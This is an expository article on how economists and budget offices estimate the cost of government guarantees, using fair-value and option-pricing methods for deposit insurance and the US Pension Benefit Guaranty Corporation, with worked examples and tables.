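# Fair-Value and Option-Pricing Estimates of What Government Guarantees Cost

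## What a government guarantee costs before anything goes wrong

A government guarantee is a promise by the state to pay if a specified loss occurs. If an insured bank fails, the government repays the depositors, and if a homeowner defaults on a guaranteed mortgage, it covers the lender's loss. Governments make similar promises about pensions, student loans, floods, terrorist attacks and nuclear accidents, and they usually charge less than a private insurer would, or nothing. In *Fiscal Exposures* (2019), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for the US Congress, counted 148 federal activities that move risk or losses onto the government. Saxena (2017), in *How to Strengthen the Management of Government Guarantees*, an International Monetary Fund guide, cites an average cost of about 6 percent of GDP for government promises of this kind that came due between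 1990 and 2014, and a worst case of 57 percent.

Economists and budget offices try to price a guarantee on the day the government makes it, before anyone knows whether the government will have to pay. Much of their work treats the guarantee as a financial option or estimates its fair value, the price it would fetch in a competitive market.

Guarantees can be explicit or implicit. An explicit guarantee is written into a law or contract, and its holder can enforce it. An implicit guarantee is only an expectation that the government would step in, though no law obliges it to. Deposit insurance up to the legal limit is explicit, while an expected rescue of a very large bank's uninsured creditors is implicit. A government can create such an expectation without meaning to. Saxena gives the example of a finance ministry that tightens its control over local government borrowing, which lenders may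 take as a sign that the ministry guarantees the debt.

Polackova (1998), in the World Bank paper *Contingent Government Liabilities*, combined this distinction with a second one, between direct and contingent liabilities. Direct liabilities, such as civil service pensions, fall due in any event. The government must pay a contingent liability only if an uncertain event happens, and all guarantees are of this kind. Polackova adds that the chance and size of the payment depend partly on outside events, such as an earthquake, and partly on how well the government designs the guarantee and supervises the people it protects.

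### Why a cash budget shows no cost

Most governments budget in cash, recording money when it comes in or goes out. As Mody and Patro (1996) describe in *Valuing and Accounting for Loan Guarantees*, a government that lends a firm $100 records $100 of spending, but if it instead guarantees a private bank's $100 loan to the same firm, it records nothing, because no government money has moved. The cost enters the budget only if the firm defaults and the bank claims on the guarantee.

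Yet the firm has received something valuable on the first day. In an example that Mody and Patro adapt from the economists Robert Merton and Zvi Bodie, a borrower buys a guarantee for $1, hands it to a lender, and borrows $10 at the risk-free rate of 10 percent. The borrower now has $9 and owes $11, an effective interest rate of 22.22 percent. If a government gives the guarantee away instead, the borrower has $10 and still owes $11, so the government has made a gift of $1. This is true even if the borrower repays in full and the guarantee never costs the government any cash, just as fire insurance is worth its premium even if the house does not burn.

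These gifts can be a large share of the credit involved. Hong and Lucas (2023) used this up-front method to value a set of pandemic credit programs that had extended $1.7 trillion. The gift averaged 67 percent of the principal, or 37 percent without the US Paycheck Protection Program, under which the government forgave most of the loans.

Charging a premium can make the cash budget even more misleading. In *Budgeting for Federal Insurance Programs*, testimony to the House of Representatives on behalf of GAO, Irving (1998) describes an insurance program that collects $1 million in premiums in its first year and is expected to pay out $3 million later. On a cash basis, the program cuts the first year's deficit by $1 million. A budget that recorded the full cost at the time of the decision would show a net cost with a present value of $2 million. (Present value is the sum today that is equivalent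 to a later payment. At 5 percent interest, $105 due in a year has a present value of $100.) Irving calls this gap the "missing premium," the premium that would cover expected losses minus the premium the government charges.

The delay affects decisions. According to Irving, many analysts thought that cash budgeting had worsened the US savings and loan crisis of the 1980s. The government could avoid an immediate outlay and a higher deficit by leaving an insolvent institution open instead of closing it, although the final loss grew. The government never budgets for some promises. In 2017 it faced a potential liability of up to $3.1 billion for each licensed space launch, and GAO found that no budget had ever included this liability.

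Irving would keep cash budgets in general. They track what the government has to borrow, and the government pays for most programs soon after deciding on them. Cash budgets work poorly for guarantees because decades can pass between the promise and the payment.

### Expected loss and market price

If the cost on the first day is not zero, how large is it? One answer is the expected loss, which is the average payout, each possible payout weighted by its probability. Take a promise to pay $100 next year with probability 2 percent, but only in a recession. Its expected loss is 2 percent of $100, or $2. (The example ignores interest to keep the numbers clean.)

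A private investor would probably want more than $2 to stand behind that promise, perhaps $3, because its risk is tied to the economy. An insurer could instead sell 10,000 promises of the same size and probability that each cover a fire in a different warehouse. It would expect to pay $20,000, and if the fires are independent, the actual bill will nearly always fall within a few thousand dollars of that. An insurer that sells 10,000 of the recession promises also expects to pay $20,000, but if one recession triggers them all, it pays either nothing or $1 million. Selling more of them does not make the average payout more predictable. Market risk is the part of a risk that moves with the whole economy, so investors cannot diversify it away. The extra return they demand for bearing it is the risk premium, which here is the third dollar.

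The third dollar is compensation for paying at a bad time. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of legislation for Congress, explains why in *Measuring the Cost of Government Activities That Involve Financial Risk* (2021). When the economy is weak, incomes are low and resources are scarce, so a given cost is harder to bear. A loss in a recession therefore outweighs an equal gain in a boom, even though the two average to zero.

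Lucas's *Reflections on What Financial Economics Can and Can't Teach Us* expresses the same idea in terms of state prices. A state price is what one pays today for a dollar that arrives only if the world turns out in one particular way. To value a guarantee, one multiplies its payout in each possible state by that state's price and adds up the results. In the example, the triggering recession has a probability of 2 percent, but a dollar delivered in that recession costs 3 cents today, so $100 delivered in it costs $3.

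Dividing the $3 price by the $100 payout gives 3 percent, the risk-neutral probability of the loss. If the loss had this probability, $3 would be a fair price to someone who cared only about averages and not about when the losses came. Morgan Stanley's *How Options Implied Probabilities Are Calculated* describes the same division for getting probabilities from the prices of traded options. With interest at 4 percent, $3 today is worth $3.12 in a year, so the risk-neutral probability is 3.12 percent.

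The 3 percent reflects both the true chance of the loss and a risk premium, so an analyst who reported it as the chance of the loss would overstate the true chance by half. An analyst can't tell the size of the error from the price alone, because a price of $3 fits both a 1 percent chance of a loss that investors dread and a 3 percent chance of a loss that they can diversify away. Getting from the price to the true probability requires a separate estimate of the risk premium.

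Raising the discount rate, as one would for a risky investment, increases the error because it lowers the estimated cost of a future payout when the cost should rise. A buyer who pays $3 for the recession promise gets back $2 on average, an expected return of minus 33 percent. Lucas notes that insurance against economy-wide risk often has an implied discount rate below the risk-free rate, and sometimes below zero.

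Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind argued in 1970 that a government need not count the third dollar, because it can spread its risks across so many projects and taxpayers that they almost vanish. Lucas replies in *Valuation of Government Policies and Projects* that this conclusion depends on an assumption, which Arrow and Lind acknowledged, that returns on the government's projects do not rise and fall with the economy. That assumption may be reasonable for some public investments, but it fits deposit insurance and mortgage guarantees poorly, because their losses are concentrated in recessions.

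The government's low borrowing rate does not reduce the cost of the risk it takes on. Investors accept that rate because taxpayers absorb the losses, through higher taxes or fewer services. In Lucas's account, this makes taxpayers the equivalent of shareholders who never chose to invest. Market prices may even understate the risk's cost to society when a government takes on unlikely losses that would coincide with a market crash, because private investors then no longer bear the full risk.

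Irving's missing premium is based on expected losses, so it would cover the first two dollars but not the third. US budget law also leaves out the third for most federal loans and loan guarantees, and CBO finds that including it can turn an apparent saving into a cost.

### A guaranteed debt as a put option

The recession promise pays all or nothing, but most guarantees pay an amount that depends on how bad things get. Finance already had a model for that kind of payoff, the put option, which is the right to sell an asset at a fixed price, called the strike, on or before a set date. Someone who holds a put with a strike of $100 gains $30 by selling a share worth $70, but lets the option lapse if the share is worth $140.

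Suppose a firm owes a lender $100, all due on one day, and the lender can claim only the firm's assets. The government guarantees the debt in full. The table applies the payoff analysis in Mody and Patro to illustrative numbers.

| Firm's assets on the due date | Lender gets from the firm | Guarantee pays | Lender's total | Put on the assets, strike $100, pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $140 | $100 | $0 | $100 | $0 |
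| $100 | $100 | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| $70 | $70 | $30 | $100 | $30 |
| $40 | $40 | $60 | $100 | $60 |

The guarantee and the put pay the same amount in every row, as if the lender could sell the firm's assets to the government for $100, whatever they were worth. The lender's total is also the same in every row, so a risky loan plus a guarantee equals a safe loan. The value of the guarantee therefore equals the value of the put, and it also equals the value of a safe loan minus the value of the risky one. An analyst can use whichever is easier to estimate.

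The option view also explains why uncertainty about the firm is expensive for the guarantor. If the assets are certain to be worth $120, the guarantee never pays. If they are equally likely to be worth $80 or $160, the average is still $120, but the guarantee pays $20 half the time, for an expected loss of $10. If the two values are $40 and $200, the expected loss is $30. The expected loss rises because the government bears the shortfalls while the firm's owners keep the gains. Longer loans generally cost more to guarantee because the assets have more time to lose value. Mody and Patro report that guarantees worth 15 percent of the underlying debt are not uncommon. Pricing these payoffs requires a formula, which Merton first applied to deposit insurance in 1977.

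The analogy is imperfect because a guarantee can change how a company behaves, which buying a put on its shares ordinarily does not. A lender who gets $100 in every row of the table has little reason to watch the borrower, and the borrower may then take more risk. Mody and Patro cite government-guaranteed railway loans in the late nineteenth century, which nobody monitored and from which speculators diverted money. An estimate that uses the firm's riskiness before the guarantee may therefore be too low. The table also does not fit some promises, such as a government's agreement to pay for damage from a terrorist attack above some amount. The payoff is one-sided in the same way, but there is no borrower whose assets could play the part of the share.

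### Three families of method

The first family of methods estimates the cost from market prices. In a calculation that Mody and Patro reproduce, Merton compared the May 1990 market prices of ten corporate bonds, none of them in default, with what their promised payments would have been worth if default were impossible. A bond of the truck maker Navistar traded at $89 against a default-free value of $100, so a full guarantee would have been worth $11. For a Continental Airlines bond, the figures were $66.00 and $109.12, so the guarantee would have been worth $43.12. The Australian state of New South Wales sets guarantee fees on the same principle. It charges its public corporations the difference between the market interest rate for a business with the same credit rating and the rate at which they borrow from the state treasury.

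The method is simple when good comparisons exist, but often they don't, partly because subsidized government cover tends to drive private competitors out of the market, as Lucas points out. Even a good comparison can mislead, because it is difficult to separate the premium for credit risk from the premium investors demand for holding something hard to sell, as Falkenheim (2021) warns in *Fair-Value Budgeting*, a CBO working paper. Some of Navistar's $11 may have been this second premium.

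Option models, the second family, compute the price of the put from the value of the firm's assets and how much that value fluctuates. Few firms' assets trade as a whole, so analysts usually estimate these two numbers from the firm's share price and debts. Saxena thinks the approach is of limited use for guarantees to individuals or government-owned companies, which generally have no traded shares.

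The third family of methods is loss simulation. The analyst models whatever would trigger a payout, such as traffic on a toll road whose revenue the government has guaranteed, runs the model through many possible futures, and looks at the spread of payouts. Chile, Colombia and Sweden do this for some infrastructure guarantees. Analysts can use simulation for guarantees that don't resemble any traded asset. But simulation directly produces only an expected loss and a range around it, so the analyst still has to estimate a risk premium, usually from market prices.

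Estimating the cost also requires a basis for the probabilities. Irving distinguishes risk, where past outcomes can be used to estimate the odds, from uncertainty, where nobody understands the underlying conditions well enough to estimate them, and places most federal insurance programs under uncertainty. Private insurers rely on long records of claims, which federal programs often lack because the insured events are rare and both the programs and the activities they cover keep changing.

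Falkenheim regards fair-value methods for loans and loan guarantees as well established, though uncertain. Analysts of bank deposit guarantees can use bank share prices and data from many past bank failures. There is far less data on severe nuclear accidents, and a guarantee against extreme losses at the few companies that train the most capable AI models would start with no record of such losses. How well each method extends to these guarantees depends on whether it needs traded prices, a loss record or both.

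## Deposit insurance priced as a put option

Comparing a guarantee to a put option describes its payoff but doesn't give its price. *An analytic derivation of the cost of deposit insurance and loan guarantees* (Merton, 1977) priced the guarantee on an insured bank's deposits with the formula that Fischer Black and Myron Scholes had published four years earlier for options on shares. Most later estimates of deposit insurance's value start from Merton's result, even when they change its assumptions.

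### From the payoff to the premium

Merton models a bank whose only debt is deposits, which the government insures in full, including interest, and which all fall due on one date. Real depositors can withdraw whenever they like, so Merton uses the date of the next audit as the due date. Laeven (2002), in *Bank Risk and Deposit Insurance*, explains that this makes sense for the insurer, which learns at the audit whether the bank is solvent and closes it if it isn't. Merton also assumes that the value of the bank's assets moves randomly until the audit, with constant volatility and no sudden jumps. The interest rate is constant, the assets pay nothing out before the audit, and investors can trade at no cost.

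Suppose the bank will owe F on the audit date. The guarantee is then a put on its assets with a strike of F.

Black and Scholes showed how to price such an option. A trader who could buy and sell the bank's assets could reproduce the option's payoff with a mix of those assets and safe bonds, adjusted continuously as the assets' value changed. The guarantee must cost the same as this mix, whose cost does not depend on how fast anyone expects the assets to grow. An analyst can therefore calculate the average payout as if the assets earned only the risk-free rate on average, then discount it at that rate. This calculation uses risk-neutral probabilities, so the price already includes the risk premium.

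When the bank fails, the insurer pays out F and takes over the assets. Let D be the present value of the insured deposits (F discounted at the risk-free rate) and V the value of the assets today. The promise to pay F if the bank fails is worth D × N(−d2) today, and the right to the assets if it fails is worth V × N(−d1). Subtracting one from the other and dividing by D gives:

Premium per dollar of deposits = N(−d2) − (V/D) × N(−d1)

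d1 = [ln(V/D) + σ²T/2] / (σ√T)

d2 = d1 − σ√T

Here σ is asset volatility, T is the number of years until the audit, ln is the natural logarithm, and N(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable (mean 0, standard deviation 1) falls below x. N(−d2) is the risk-neutral probability that the bank fails. N(−d1) is the share of the assets' present value that comes from outcomes in which the bank fails. It is smaller than N(−d2) because the assets are worth little in those outcomes. The risk-free rate does not appear in the final formula because the deposits grow at that rate, as do the assets on average.

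### Why doubling volatility raises the premium ninefold

Take a bank with $108 of assets for every $100 of deposits and one year to the audit.

| | Volatility 5% | Volatility 10% |
|---|---|---|
| d1 | 1.564 | 0.820 |
| d2 | 1.514 | 0.720 |
| N(−d1) | 0.0589 | 0.2062 |
| N(−d2), risk-neutral chance of failure | 0.0650 | 0.2359 |
| Premium per $100 of deposits | $0.14 | $1.32 |
| Average shortfall if the bank fails, per $100 | $2.14 | $5.58 |

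For the safer bank, the formula gives 0.0650 − 1.08 × 0.0589, or about 0.0014, which is 14 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). For the riskier bank, it gives 0.2359 − 1.08 × 0.2062, or about 0.0132, which is 132 basis points.

The assets have to lose about 7.4 percent of their value before the insurer pays anything. That is a fall of about one and a half standard deviations when volatility is 5 percent, but only about three-quarters of one when volatility is 10 percent. The higher volatility makes failure 3.6 times as likely. It also makes the average shortfall in a failure 2.6 times as large, because the assets can fall further. Together, these effects make the insurer's expected payout about nine and a half times as large.

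The premium is so sensitive to volatility because the bank has a cushion. If it had exactly $100 of assets for $100 of deposits, doubling the volatility would only double the premium, from $1.99 to $3.99. For the bank with the $8 cushion, an analyst who estimated volatility at 6 percent when it was really 5 would get a premium of 29 basis points, more than twice the correct figure. The formula's percentage errors are therefore largest for sound banks, which make up most of the industry in normal times.

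### Working back from share prices

Nobody observes V or σ, so analysts infer them from the price of the bank's shares. This works because a share is also an option on the bank's assets. Shareholders get whatever is left after the depositors, and nothing if the assets fall short, which is the payoff of a call option (the right to buy at a fixed price). With E for the market value of the shares and σE for their volatility, the same assumptions give two equations:

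E = V × N(d1) − D × N(d2)

σE = σ × V × N(d1) / E

The second equation reflects leverage. Shares are a small part of the bank's value, so a 1 percent change in the value of the assets changes the value of the shares by much more than 1 percent. An analyst takes E, σE and D from market data and accounts, then solves the two equations for V and σ. If the shares are worth $8.14 per $100 of deposits and have a volatility of 62 percent, the solution matches the less risky bank in the table. Shares worth $9.32 with a volatility of 92 percent give the riskier one. In both cases the shares are worth more than the $8 cushion, and the excess is the value of the insurance, for which this bank has paid nothing.

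According to Laeven, Marcus and Shaked (1984) were the first to apply Merton's model to data. In *The valuation of FDIC deposit insurance using option-pricing estimates*, they tested whether the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures US bank deposits, charged too much or too little. Ronn and Verma (1986), in *Pricing Risk-Adjusted Deposit Insurance*, objected that this earlier work used the value the banks' assets would have without insurance. They proposed solving the two equations above, in which the assets include the value of the insurance.

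Their premiums differed enormously between banks. Sato, Ramachandran and Kang (1990), in *Risk Adjusted Deposit Insurance for Japanese Banks*, restate ten of them as multiples of the premium for the Bank of New York. The premium for Continental Illinois, which needed an FDIC rescue in 1984, is 43 times as large, Citicorp's is about 10 times, and J.P. Morgan's is one-fiftieth. At the time, the FDIC charged every bank the same rate, one-twelfth of 1 percent of deposits, and rebates cut the cost to 3 or 4 basis points.

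Laeven credits the economist Jin-Chuan Duan with pointing out a statistical flaw in this method. Ronn and Verma treat the volatility of the shares as constant, but in Merton's model it changes with the size of the cushion. Duan instead estimates the asset volatility that best explains the whole history of share prices. Laeven applied Duan's method to 144 listed banks in 14 economies in the 1990s and found that the resulting premiums had some power to predict which banks would get into trouble. That supports using the premiums to rank banks, but it doesn't show that their level is right.

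The estimates of the guarantee's value may also be too high, because a loan can pay back no more than principal and interest, whereas the assets in Merton's model can rise without limit. Ritchken, Thomson and Popova (1995), in *The Changing Role of Banks and the Changing Value of Deposit Guarantees*, therefore model the bank's assets as loans to firms that may default. They argue that ignoring the cap on repayment can overstate both the gains from risk-taking and the value of the guarantee.

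### When the regulator closes the bank

Unlike the seller of an ordinary put, a deposit insurer can force the option to pay out early. Ruud (2007), in *The Fair Value of the Federal Deposit Insurance Guarantee*, a CBO working paper, points out that regulators can do this by closing a bank before the shortfall grows. If they could measure a bank's assets accurately at every moment, they would close it as soon as it became insolvent, and the guarantee would cost almost nothing. Regulators give up this protection when they let an insolvent institution stay open, which is called forbearance.

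Suppose a bank's assets have fallen to $97 for every $100 of deposits. Closing it today costs the insurer $3. If the regulator waits a year, then by Merton's formula the guarantee is worth $3.82 with asset volatility of 5 percent and $5.61 with volatility of 10 percent. The owners, who would get nothing if the bank closed today, hold shares worth $0.82 at the lower volatility and $2.61 at the higher. They gain $1.79 by doubling the bank's asset volatility, a strategy economists call gambling for resurrection, and the insurer loses the same amount.

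Ruud included both problems in a simulation of 231 listed banks and bank holding companies, using 2004 data. In the simulation, regulators audit once a year and on average close a bank only when its liabilities reach 109 percent of its assets. Banks that run short of capital raise their asset volatility by 60 percent, a figure Ruud chose so that the simulated failure rate would match the default record of firms with similar credit ratings. The fair value of the guarantee over five years was about $1.2 billion, or about $4 billion when scaled up to all insured institutions. Expected losses were under $2 million in the first year and more than $400 million in the fifth, because well-capitalized banks take time to weaken. A model that covered only the period up to the next annual audit would therefore have estimated the cost of the insurance at almost zero.

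In *Pricing Deposit Insurance in the United Kingdom*, a Bank of England study, Maude and Perraudin (1995) tested how much the closure rule matters by valuing the guarantee on the deposits of eight large UK banks under several rules, with data from 1983 to 1994. Two versions use Merton's model with a yearly audit. In one, the regulator closes a bank whose assets are worth less than its deposits. In the other, which follows Ronn and Verma, the regulator adds money to restore solvency unless the assets have fallen below 97 percent of deposits. Two further models let a bank stay open well past insolvency. These give a one-off value for the whole future of the guarantee. The table also converts this value to a yearly rate at a real interest rate of 3 percent, which Maude and Perraudin use to interpret their results.

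| Closure rule | One-off value, % of deposits | Yearly premium, % of deposits |
|---|---|---|
| Close if assets are below deposits at the audit | – | 0.13 to 5.14 |
| Close if assets are below 97% of deposits at the audit | – | 0.29 to 6.01 |
| Close when shareholders stop covering losses | 6.00 to 20.59 | about 0.18 to 0.62 |
| Subsidize the bank to postpone closure | 4.13 to 17.46 | about 0.12 to 0.52 |

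In Merton's model, the 3 percent forbearance more than doubled the premium for the safest bank and raised it by about a sixth for the riskiest. Premiums in the last two rows are lower, even though closure comes later, because in those models shareholders put in new money to keep a troubled bank open and the banks start out much further from closure. The comparison therefore reflects both a different closure rule and a different model of the bank. The ranking of banks also changed. The bank with the highest premium in Merton's model had a premium close to the average when shareholders decided how long to keep the bank open.

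Maude and Perraudin call the Merton premiums implausibly large, and their tables suggest a reason. The eight banks rank in the same order by estimated asset volatility as by the week-to-week volatility of their deposits. Deposit inflows increase a bank's assets, and some of this growth seems to have raised the model's estimate of risk, although it is weak evidence about the quality of the bank's loans. The premiums are also upper limits because they are calculated as if the authorities would protect every deposit, while the UK scheme at the time covered only 75 percent of the first £20,000 and recovered its costs from other banks.

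Premium estimates for Japanese banks were similarly sensitive to the closure point. When Sato and colleagues lowered it from 97 to 94 percent of a bank's debts, the premium for Hokkaido Takushoku, one of the riskiest large banks in their sample, rose from about 8 to about 49 basis points. Since regulators do not announce how long they will tolerate insolvency, an analyst has to guess the closure point.

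The US savings and loan associations, which took deposits and mostly made home mortgages, were the most expensive case of forbearance. Hundreds of them became insolvent in the 1980s and bankrupted their federal insurer. The clean-up cost about $150 billion, and taxpayers paid most of it. It is hard to establish how much of this cost came from waiting, but evidence on commercial banks from the same period shows how waiting happens. George French, in the FDIC (1991) *Banking Review*, studied 347 banks that failed in 1989 and 1990. Supervisors had classed 64 percent of them as problem banks more than two years before they failed, so in most cases they knew early enough to act. But the banks' accounts hid the size of the losses. GAO examined 39 failed banks and found that the reserves they needed for bad loans rose from $2.1 billion to $9.4 billion after the FDIC revalued their assets.

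The FDIC's average cost in the failures of 1987 to 1989 ranged from 10 to 51 percent of the failed banks' assets, depending on their size and how it resolved them. In Merton's model with prompt closure, the loss would be close to zero. French warned against blaming the whole difference on delay, because failure itself destroys value. Good customers and staff leave, and buyers want a discount for loans they don't know. He favored earlier closure, with limited exceptions, but thought claims of massive and costless savings were overblown. In 1991, Congress required regulators to close banks before their capital ran out and required the FDIC to charge riskier banks more.

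### When many banks fail together

Merton's formula prices the insurance on one bank at a time. Adding up the fair premiums gives the fair price of insuring many banks, whether or not they tend to fail together, but it does not show how large a fund the insurer needs. Fifty banks like the calmer one in the example, each with $100 billion of deposits, would together pay premiums of about $7 billion a year. At the failure rate built into the price, about three would fail in an average year. If all fifty failed in the same year, with the average shortfall, the insurer would owe about $107 billion, or fifteen years of premiums.

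McCulloch (1978), in *Interest Rate Risk and Capital Adequacy for Traditional Banks and Financial Intermediaries*, describes how a rise in interest rates can threaten all banks at the same time. Banks take deposits that customers can withdraw at any time, but hold loans and bonds that run for years and lose value when rates rise. In most years no bank fails for this reason, but once every 10 or 100 years, depending on how much risk they take, all of them are in trouble. McCulloch concludes that the insurer should keep the premiums from years without such failures and not treat them as profit.

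For years, US law based deposit insurance premiums on the size of the insurance fund rather than on a fair price. Pennacchi (2002), in *Bank Deposit Insurance and Business Cycles*, notes that more than 90 percent of US banks were then paying no premium, partly because the fund had reached its legal target of 1.25 percent of insured deposits. But the fund's size depends on past failures, so it is a poor guide to a fair premium, which depends on future ones. The rule also raised premiums after a wave of failures, when banks could least afford them.

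Pennacchi calculated what 42 US banks should have paid for deposit insurance between 1987 and 1996. With contracts that reset every year, the premium that would have covered expected losses averaged 7.9 cents per $100 of liabilities. The fair premium averaged 12.1 cents because it also included a risk premium of 4.2 cents. Fair premiums varied widely between banks, with half below 3 cents and the highest at $1.20.

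Pennacchi also examined contracts that would make premiums steadier. Each bank would hold five overlapping five-year contracts, with one resetting each year, so bad news would change only a fifth of its premium at a time. The fair premium rose to 16.0 cents, although expected losses fell slightly, to 7.1 cents. Steadier premiums protect banks in a crisis by leaving taxpayers with more of the cost, so the risk premium more than doubles.

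Episcopos, in *The Implied Bank Insurance Fund Under Credit Risk*, accounts for the fund's own limits by treating deposit insurance as a put whose seller may run out of money. This put is worth less than one whose seller can always pay. Its value is what the fund itself provides, and the difference is an implicit promise of more money from other banks or taxpayers. In calculations for forty large US bank holding companies, each addition to the fund increased protection by less than the one before. For the same reason, a crisis that used up much of the fund would weaken its protection more than the previous year's contributions had strengthened it.

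### What the FDIC charges, and a market with little history

The FDIC now charges by risk but does not use Merton's formula. It sets each bank's rate using supervisors' ratings and financial measures such as capital and loan quality, then applies that rate to the bank's assets minus its tangible equity. Rates in 2023 ranged from 2.5 to 42 basis points, according to Acker and Jacewitz in an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City. The calmer bank's 14 basis points in the example would fall within that range, but the riskier bank's 132 would be about three times the maximum.

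In the spring of 2023, three large banks failed within two months. The FDIC first estimated its losses at about $20 billion for Silicon Valley Bank, $2.5 billion for Signature Bank and $13 billion for First Republic. Silicon Valley Bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose, as in McCulloch's model. At Silicon Valley Bank and Signature, the government protected deposits above the $250,000 insurance limit, and the FDIC charged other banks a special fee to recover the cost. A premium based only on insured deposits would have left out much of what the government ended up guaranteeing.

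Acker and Jacewitz applied the formula to stablecoins, digital tokens whose issuers promise to keep them at a fixed value, usually one dollar. Nobody insures stablecoins, and they are too new to have a long record of failures. Because the issuers have no traded shares, Acker and Jacewitz estimated volatility from the tokens' market prices and took assets and liabilities from the issuers' voluntary reports. Four large issuers had an average cushion of about 0.9 percent of assets, against about 9.5 percent for banks. Guaranteeing their tokens for 90 days would have cost between almost nothing and nearly 13 cents per dollar, at an annual rate, depending on the issuer and the date.

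The formula can therefore produce a price without a record of losses, as long as an asset related to the issuer is traded. But a token's price also moves when traders rush to buy or sell, even if the cash and Treasury bills behind it are safe. There have been too few failures to show how much of the 13 cents reflects the risk of loss.

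## Pension insurance and the Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation

A pension insurer has to watch two balance sheets, the company's and the pension fund's, while a deposit insurer watches only the bank's. The company keeps its pension plan in a separate fund, and either one can run short without the other. In the United States, the Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation (PBGC), a government corporation that Congress created in 1974, insures private-sector defined-benefit plans, which promise a set monthly payment in retirement. In fiscal year 2025 it insured about 30 million people in some 23,500 plans, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation (PBGC)* (2026).

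PBGC runs two separately funded programs. The single-employer program covers 18.4 million people in plans that one company sponsors. When such a plan fails, PBGC takes it over and pays the pensions, up to $93,477 a year for someone who retires at 65 from a plan that ends in 2026. The multiemployer program covers 11.1 million people in union-negotiated plans to which several companies contribute. When one of these plans runs out of money, PBGC lends to it instead of taking it over, and the loan is seldom repaid. The multiemployer guarantee is at most $12,870 a year for someone with 30 years of work.

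Both programs depend mainly on premiums that Congress sets, investment income and, in the single-employer program, the assets of failed plans. By law, the United States is not liable for PBGC's debts, so the explicit guarantee is limited to PBGC's own funds. Holtz-Eakin, then director of CBO, warned in his Senate testimony *The Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation* (2005) that benefit cuts might exceed 90 percent if those funds ran out. Many observers expected Congress to step in if that happened, which made the rest of the promise an implicit guarantee.

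### Two failures at once

A single-employer plan costs PBGC money only if the plan is underfunded and its sponsor can no longer make up the gap. A healthy company with an underfunded plan must contribute more, and a bankrupt company with a fully funded plan leaves enough to cover the pensions. Total underfunding is therefore a poor measure of PBGC's exposure. It was more than $450 billion in 2004. *The Risk Exposure of the Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation* (Kiska, Lucas and Phaup 2005), a CBO paper, estimated the cost of the next ten years of claims at about a seventh of that amount.

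Sponsor bankruptcies and pension shortfalls tend to happen together. In a recession, more companies go bankrupt, the shares in their pension funds lose value, and interest rates usually fall, which raises the present value of the pensions they owe. Suppose a plan owes $100 and a recession comes one year in ten. In a recession, the plan is $40 short and its sponsor has a 10 percent chance of failing. In other years, the plan is fully funded and its sponsor has a 1 percent chance of failing. The expected claim is 10 percent of 10 percent of $40, or 40 cents a year. Multiplying the average chance of failure (1.9 percent) by the average shortfall ($4) would give less than 8 cents.

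Pension insurance also differs from an ordinary put because the strike moves. A failing sponsor hands PBGC the plan's assets, whose value is uncertain, and in return PBGC takes on the pensions, whose value is uncertain too. This is an exchange option, the right to swap one risky asset for another. Merton's deposit insurance formula still works if the ratio of plan assets to pension liabilities replaces the ratio of bank assets to deposits, and if σ is the volatility of that funding ratio:

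σ² = σA² + σL² − 2ρσAσL

Here σA and σL are the volatilities of the assets and the liabilities, and ρ is the correlation between them. The last term makes the plan's investments matter in an unexpected way. van Binsbergen, Novy-Marx and Rauh (2014), in *Financial Valuation of PBGC Insurance with Market-Implied Default Probabilities*, estimated a volatility of 16.6 percent for shares and 10.2 percent for ten-year bonds, with a correlation of about −0.32. If the pensions behave like those bonds, a fully funded plan has these values one year ahead:

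| Plan invests in | Volatility of funding ratio | Value of the right to swap, per $100 of pensions |
|---|---|---|
| Matching bonds | 0% | $0 |
| Cash | 10.2% | $4.07 |
| Shares | 22.1% | $8.79 |

Cash is risky for a pension plan because the pensions become more expensive when interest rates fall, and cash does not keep up. Shares are riskier for the plan than on their own because they have tended to fall when bonds rise. But the sponsor can use the right only if it fails. With a 2 percent risk-neutral chance of failure, independent of the funding ratio, the $8.79 falls to about 18 cents. If failure is more likely when the plan is short, the insurance is worth more.

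### When a company would use the option

Pension insurance has no fixed expiration date like the bank audit in Merton's model, so its value depends on what causes a plan to end. *Corporate Pension Policy and the Value of PBGC Insurance* (Marcus, 1987) solves for that value under two assumptions about what triggers termination.

In one version, a solvent company can end its plan whenever it likes. The law at the time seemed to allow this if the company gave PBGC the plan's assets plus 30 percent of its net worth. A company with $100 million of promised pensions, $60 million in the fund and $50 million of net worth would hand over $75 million and leave PBGC $25 million short. A company could probably end a plan this way only once. When AlloyTek tried to, PBGC settled in 1981 by accepting the plan on the condition that AlloyTek never set up another of the same kind.

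Since using the option destroys it, a company should wait until the gain is large. Let s be the backing for the plan (the fund plus 30 percent of net worth) divided by the value of the pensions. The company ends the plan when s falls to a critical level K. Until then:

Insurance value per dollar of pensions = (1 − K) × (K/s)^h, where K = h/(1 + h)

The company gains 1 − K per dollar of pensions when it ends the plan, and the second factor discounts that gain for the time until it does so and for the chance that it never does. The exponent h depends on interest rates, volatility and how fast the backing and the pensions grow. In Marcus's base case, with no growth in either, h is about 1.56 and K is 0.61. The insurance on a plan whose backing equals its pensions is then worth 0.39 × 0.61^1.56, or 18 percent of the pensions.

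Congress largely closed this route in 1986. A company can now end an underfunded plan only if it is in bankruptcy or meets another test of financial distress. This rule is close to the other version, in which a plan ends only when the company's assets fall to the value of its debts.

Even then, a company can raise the value of its insurance by underfunding. Each extra dollar contributed to a plan saves the same amount of tax but reduces the value of the insurance by less than the dollar before it. A company that maximizes its value therefore funds its plan either as much or as little as the law allows. The minimum suits companies in trouble, which have little tax to save and a good chance of leaving PBGC to cover the shortfall. A fully funded plan can therefore also be expensive to insure, if its sponsor has enough debt to fail eventually and enough time to let the plan become underfunded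 first.

Marcus applied both versions to 87 large companies, using 1982 data. He estimated that the insurance was worth $6.7 billion to $20.6 billion if companies could end plans at will, and $5.6 billion to $22.0 billion if plans ended only in bankruptcy. He meant these as upper and lower bounds, respectively, but the ranges were similar because the totals depended more on the interest rate and on how companies fund their plans than on the rule for ending them. PBGC's reserves for future benefits were $1.14 billion.

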